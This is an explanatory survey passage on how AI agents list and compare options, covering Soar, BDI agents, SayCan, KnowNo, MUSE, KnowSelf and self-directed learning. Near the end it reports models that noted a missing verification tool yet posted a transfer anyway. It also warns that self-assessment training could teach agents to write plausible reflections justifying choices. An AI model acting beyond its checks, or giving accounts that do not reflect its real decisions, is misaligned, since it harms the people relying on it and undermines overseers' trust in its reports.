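An embedded agent updates its beliefs about what it will do and what will happen as it observes its own actions and the events around it. It uses these predictions to plan, favouring the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken, an approach called evidential decision theory. When it faces an exact copy of itself, it takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates.

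Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is among those it considers possible, even when that universe contains other agents that are still learning. They also prove that groups of such agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

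It is hard to guarantee that the true universe is among those an agent considers possible, because the true universe contains agents with beliefs about each other. Meulemans and colleagues guarantee this for idealised agents that start by considering every computable universe and give simpler ones more weight. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. No real computer could run these agents, but they show that an agent can consistently predict its own actions and still choose between them.

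The agents also avoid the proof in the five-and-ten problem, because they weigh evidence and don't act on the first suitable theorem. It is more doubtful that they avoid the mistake behind it. Suppose an embedded agent believes that the ten would yield nothing, and so always takes the five. It correctly predicts that it will take the five and receive five dollars, and never observes anything that contradicts its belief about the ten. Its policy is also the best response to its beliefs. The convergence results alone don't rule this out, because an agent can't learn from actions it never takes.

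Evidential reasoning can also leave an agent open to blackmail, as Soares and Fallenstein illustrate. An honest researcher can predict an agent perfectly and knows whether a scandal is about to cost the agent $150 million. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the request pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But the payment can't affect whether there is one, and the researcher can exploit such agents whenever there is no scandal.

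Meulemans and colleagues consider their agents a useful model of current AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict both actions and observations. A language model trained on records of past bookings learns to predict both the tool calls and their results. This could produce a statistical version of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that in those records, agents messaged the traveller mainly when a trip was already going wrong. Messages would then tend to come before failed bookings, and the model might learn to predict that a booking will fail after a message. The agent would pay for the Wednesday flight without asking, so its own runs would add no evidence that asking works. Developers could correct this by having the agent message the traveller in randomly chosen practice runs, including ones where nothing has gone wrong, and training it on the results.

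## Designs and training methods for examining options

Practice runs can teach the booking agent what usually happens after it messages the traveller, but they don't ensure that it considers sending a message before it pays. Developers can build that step into the program or train the model to take it. Building it in is the much older approach, and its most thorough version is to write down every option.

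### Soar and the tie between options

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, meaning fixed software on which people build agents for many different tasks. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar agents act by selecting "operators", which may be external actions or internal steps such as recalling a fact. Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them, and carry out the selected one. Every rule that matches the situation fires, and the rules only contribute knowledge to the choice of operator, whereas in many rule-based programs choosing a rule means choosing an action.

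Suppose a programmer rebuilt the booking agent in Soar. After the flight search, one decision cycle would go like this:

1. The two fares and the diary entry enter working memory, which holds the agent's picture of its situation.
2. One rule proposes paying for any flight that arrives before the meeting, so it fires twice. Another rule proposes messaging the traveller.
3. Evaluation rules add preferences, such as "reject this" or "this is better than that". One of them rejects the 340-euro flight because it is over budget.
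4. A fixed procedure removes the rejected operators, then any that are worse than another candidate. If some of the rest are marked "best", it keeps only those.
5. If one operator is left, the agent carries it out.

Two operators remain in this example: paying for the Wednesday flight and messaging the traveller. If no rule compares them, the agent reaches a tie impasse, and Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace that starts with a list of the tied operators. There the agent can simulate the result of each one, search its memory, or ask someone. Once it concludes that messaging is better, it adds that preference, which breaks the tie.

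Soar, a long-established agent architecture, distinguishes indifference from a tie. In the Soar manual's example, three blocks on a table allow six possible moves, and the program marks all six as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. In a tie, the agent lacks the knowledge to choose, and this triggers further reasoning. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) contrasts this with ACT-R, another long-established architecture, in which matching rules compete and the agent applies the winner.

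Soar also opens a substate when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but doesn't know how to carry it out. An agent can therefore notice when it has no options, but not when one is missing while others remain, because it considers only the operators its rules propose. Laird adds that programmers often write these rules so that the agent doesn't propose every legal action.

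Because the proposals are in working memory, other rules can refer to them. The system could count the proposals and conclude that two are too few, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from a robot, but only if a programmer had written a rule for doing so.

After a substate produces a result, Soar can turn the reasoning into a new rule through a process called chunking. On the next similar trip, the rebuilt agent would immediately prefer to message the traveller, without imagining either result. It would behave as it did before, but by reacting to the situation instead of comparing alternatives.

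Soar's main weakness is its dependence on hand-written rules, but language models can now supply some of the missing knowledge. *CogRec* (2025), a recommender system, sends a description of each impasse to a language model and uses chunking to store the answer as a permanent rule, so bad advice could also become permanent.

### Belief, desire and intention

Another design from the same tradition has a component that only lists options. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes agents that store beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions, which are the courses of action the agent has adopted. In each cycle, an option generator reads recent events and returns a list of options. A deliberation procedure selects some of them and adds them to the intentions, and the agent carries out any action that is due. The agent then collects new events and drops intentions that it has fulfilled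 or can no longer fulfil.

Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that no computer could run the ideal version, which requires the agent to work out everything that follows from its beliefs. In the practical version, options come from a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it and a precondition, which is the situation that must hold for the plan to work. A booking agent of this kind wouldn't list "pay for the flight" as an option if it believed the bank had blocked its card, but it would if it wrongly believed the card worked.

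Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, with one agent for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft can often reach the runway at its assigned time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed. The agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient of these. The engineers had made part of each choice in advance, and an agent couldn't consider the options they had left out.

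An agent's intentions serve to limit how often it reconsiders its options. An agent that compares all its options again after every change may spend its time calculating, while one that never reconsiders may continue with a plan that has stopped working. In OASIS, the agent that decided the landing order kept to its schedule until every aircraft had landed or it believed that the next one couldn't arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reschedule, even if a slightly better order had become available.

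### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Soar and OASIS relied on people to describe each action and when it was possible. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) had a robot learn much of this. Their SayCan system combined a language model with a kitchen robot that had a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. A language model alone might answer a request to clean up a spill by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, even if the room had none.

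SayCan gives each skill two numbers. The first is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The second is the estimated chance that the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now, which a separate network learns from attempts that people have rated as successes or failures. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

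score(skill) = P(description | instruction) × P(success | current situation)

The numbers below are invented to show the calculation. Someone has spilled a drink, and the robot can't yet see a sponge.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The language model alone would try to pick up the sponge before finding it. SayCan looks for a sponge first, adds that step to the text, and scores the options again, repeating this until the best option is "done". Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and found that taking the chance of success into account nearly doubled performance.

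This is an explicit comparison of options, but a narrow one. The second number is an affordance expressed as a probability, and it covers only the next skill, so the robot can't tell when one skill would make a later one impossible. The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and ignores any harm it does, so dropping a glass counts the same as dropping a sponge. Since only the ranking matters, the robot performs the top skill even if its score is very low or barely ahead of the next.

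### Asking when more than one option remains

A robot that has no clear preference between two actions could ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when it should. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

In one design for robots, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores. The software keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

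A technique called conformal prediction sets the threshold. The researchers collect practice situations, label the right option in each, and record an error score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. Suppose they have 19 situations and want the robot to keep the right option at least 90 per cent of the time. They rank the error scores from smallest to largest and take number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

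This works because the error score of a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked among the old scores, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain options and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.80, the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. Poor confidence scores lower the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 practice situations. KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods they compared it with. For tasks with several steps, they set the threshold using the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step. Otherwise errors would accumulate, since five independent steps that are each 90 per cent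 reliable all succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers actions the model didn't list. If it remains alongside another option and is correct, the person supplies the missing action. The model still has to give the fifth option enough probability, which requires it to detect, at least roughly, that its list is incomplete.

The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly and on new situations resembling those used for calibration. If a booking agent was calibrated on domestic trips, the guarantee could fail on its first trip abroad. The threshold is also the same however serious a mistake would be. Being right 90 per cent of the time is useful when an agent chooses which calendar to open, but poor when it buys non-refundable tickets. A developer could set a stricter threshold for payments.

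### Scoring whole plans

In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) had agents score whole plans by their predicted chance of success, whereas KnowNo scores the next step. In the version for language models, the model writes five possible continuations at every step, each containing actions and their expected results. A small trained network estimates how likely each continuation is to complete the task, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring one.

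In one household task, the agent had just picked up a bowl it needed to clean. It gave a plan to go to the sink a score of 0.87, and gave two plans to pick up the bowl again scores of 0.63 and 0.64. A comparison agent without this scoring tried to pick up the bowl again and never recovered.

MUSE completed 84 per cent of 134 new household tasks, compared with 45 per cent for Reflexion, in which an agent writes itself notes after each attempt. After five practice attempts at each task, the figures were 90 and 51 per cent. But the scoring may not explain most of the difference. Before the practice attempts, MUSE already had most of its advantage, even though the network's predictions had an AUROC of only 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Valiente and Pilly had also fine-tuned MUSE's language model on successful attempts, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning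 from that of the scoring.

Practice raised the AUROC to 0.93. By then the network had trained on five attempts at the task it was tested on, so it may have learned which tasks the agent tends to fail rather than which plans are good. Knowing which tasks it tends to fail would not help the agent choose between plans for the same task.

A second version of MUSE controlled a simulated robot arm and solved seven of ten new tasks, while a standard reinforcement learning agent solved none. Before acting, this version repeatedly adjusted its internal state to raise its predicted chance of success, rather than comparing a list of plans. An agent can therefore use an estimate of its own competence without examining separate options.

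Many agents have no separate step for listing and scoring options. Robot models such as RT-2 learn from large collections of recorded movements and produce movements directly, so they have no list of skills to inspect. Valiente and Pilly doubt that such training is enough, because it is impractical to prepare an agent for every possible change in its surroundings. Most language-model agents also read a tool list and write the next call directly, and any comparison happens in their reasoning text or inside the network. But some newer systems still list and score options. The robot arm that used a language model to list workable skills resembles SayCan with the roles rearranged, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent proposes, evaluates and selects computations in much the same way that Soar handles operators.

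### Training an agent to recognise its situation

Instead of adding a scoring component, developers can train the model itself to recognise when its first idea isn't good enough. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this with KnowSelf, a method described in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*. They began with recorded solutions to tasks and asked an untrained model for the next action at each step. If its answer differed from the recorded one, they asked it to think again. They labelled each step according to the outcome.

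| Label | First answer | Second answer | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking | Right | Not needed | The right action |
| Slow thinking | Wrong | Right | The wrong action, a marker for reflection, the reflection, and the right action |
| Knowledgeable thinking | Wrong | Wrong | A marker for knowledge, a piece of advice, and the right action |

The advice comes from a small collection of tips, such as putting down one object before picking up the next. The model was first trained to imitate the labelled text, then, where it still made mistakes, to prefer the right text to its own wrong version. When the trained agent writes the knowledge marker, software selects a tip and adds it to the model's input.

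KnowSelf was tested with Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2B on the same kind of household tasks as MUSE. For comparison, ETO learns from failed attempts without outside advice, while KnowAgent and WKM receive advice at every step.

| Method | Tasks solved, Llama-8B | Tasks solved, Gemma-2B | Actions with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompting only) | 27.6% | 9.0% | None |
| ETO | 78.4% | 71.6% | None |
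| KnowAgent | 75.4% | 73.9% | All |
| WKM | 77.6% | 76.1% | All |
| KnowSelf | 84.3% | 79.9% | 15% (Llama), 26% (Gemma) |

On a simulated shopping site, KnowSelf scored 67.1 with the Llama model, compared with 63.9 for ETO and 61.8 for KnowAgent. The weaker model asked for advice more often on both kinds of task, which is what we would expect if the markers reflect ability. Giving KnowSelf advice at every step made it perform worse.

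It is less clear that the agent learned when it needs advice. Qiao and colleagues could test this by giving it the same number of tips at randomly chosen steps. They could also train the Llama model on labels made from Gemma's mistakes. If Llama did just as well, it would mainly be learning which steps are hard for any model. The labels also describe the model before training, so some may be out of date once it learns the right actions.

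A more serious problem for an agent's view of its options is that KnowSelf counts an action as right only if it matches the recorded one. Suppose the recording shows the booking agent messaging the traveller, and the model proposes searching from another airport. The search might work equally well, but KnowSelf would label it a mistake. Training on such labels could teach an agent to discard good alternatives and write plausible reflections to justify discarding them.

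Qiao and colleagues also calculated the output probabilities that each layer of the network would give the markers. The knowledge marker became likely only in the last few layers, so they conclude that the agent decides late whether to seek advice. However, this method shows only when the decision appears in the output probabilities. A probe might find the information behind the decision in earlier layers.

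Two other methods from 2025, SMART and MeCo, target unnecessary tool calls. SMART trains a model on solutions that use a tool for some steps and the model's own knowledge for others, with written reasons for the choice. MeCo decides whether to call a tool using a score read from the model's activations, without retraining the model. Probe&Prefill also uses such a score.

KnowSelf, like SMART, trains the model to imitate prepared examples. Qiao and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a possible next step, and researchers have since used it to train agents to control their planning and to reward them for accurately estimating their chances of success. Rewarding results avoids the problem of training on a single recorded action, because an agent that finds a different route to Lisbon still gets credit. But it encourages the agent to consider alternatives only when doing so improves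 the results.

### Agents that choose how to learn

In all these methods, people decide what the agent should learn and how. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents can't keep improving across many fields unless they take over some of these decisions. They call metacognition "extrinsic" when a fixed, human-designed procedure controls the learning and "intrinsic" when the agent does. An agent with intrinsic metacognition would assess its abilities, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether the plan worked.

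Fixed procedures can stop working for two reasons. First, a procedure designed for one field may not suit another. For example, training on solutions with correct answers works for mathematics but not for tasks with no answer key. Second, an agent can outgrow its procedure. If it becomes better at producing solutions than at checking them, a loop that relies on its own checking may stop helping.

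Liu and van der Schaar found few if any agents that revise how they learn. Their examples range from STaR, in which researchers set the whole learning process, to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager keeps track of its skills, proposes its next tasks, and saves each new skill as code. It outperformed a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum, but it applies the same learning method to every task.

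The Voyager result supports letting an agent choose its own tasks, at least in Minecraft. The broader claim has much weaker support because its proponents compare systems that differ in many other ways, and they acknowledge that it needs systematic study. One of their three examples, a simulation of people's daily lives, wasn't mainly designed to acquire problem-solving skills.

By that definition, KnowSelf's metacognition is mostly extrinsic. The agent chooses when to reflect during a task, but people chose the labels, the examples and the training method. An agent with intrinsic metacognition would also treat ways of learning as options, and could choose one because it would make more actions available later. For example, a booking agent might practise reading complicated fare rules so that it could handle refunds.

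That would be useful, but it would make the agent's future abilities harder for people to predict. Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent left to direct its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift from human values. They therefore recommend sharing control. People could set goals and limits while the agent plans within them, or hand over more decisions as the agent proves trustworthy.

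The problem of unchosen options also arises in testing such an agent. Liu and van der Schaar note that judging a learning decision often means finding out whether a better one was available. The agent's progress alone can't show this, because a poor plan may still produce some improvement.

### Better reports or better decisions

Training an agent to assess itself may improve its self-reports without changing how it chooses actions. This training rewards the model for producing certain text, and the network may be able to produce that text without drawing on whatever determines its tool calls.

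Some evidence supports this worry. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 correctly wrote that a verification tool was missing and then posted the transfer anyway. The known failures of language models listed in the survey by Liu and colleagues include reasoning that contradicts the final answer and reflection that reinforces an error instead of correcting it. The survey also describes a continuing disagreement over whether models have metacognition or only imitate it.

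But an agent's text is part of its next input, so changing what it writes can change what it does. Sun and colleagues altered models' tool calls just by choosing the first sentence of their replies. KnowSelf's knowledge marker has a more direct effect, because it causes software to fetch advice. In MUSE, ordinary code selects the plan with the highest score, so the assessment always determines the action. The objection therefore applies most strongly to reports that an agent writes after acting and to reflections that no other part of the system uses.

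Researchers could test both cases by training two copies of the booking agent, one to describe its alternatives only after each booking and the other to write the same descriptions before each payment. If the first copy's descriptions became more accurate but it still paid without asking just as often, the training would have improved only its reports. For the second copy, researchers could edit the description just before the agent acts, changing "the traveller may not want to stay overnight" to "the traveller has agreed to stay overnight". If the agent still stopped to ask about Wednesday night, the description probably wasn't guiding its choice.
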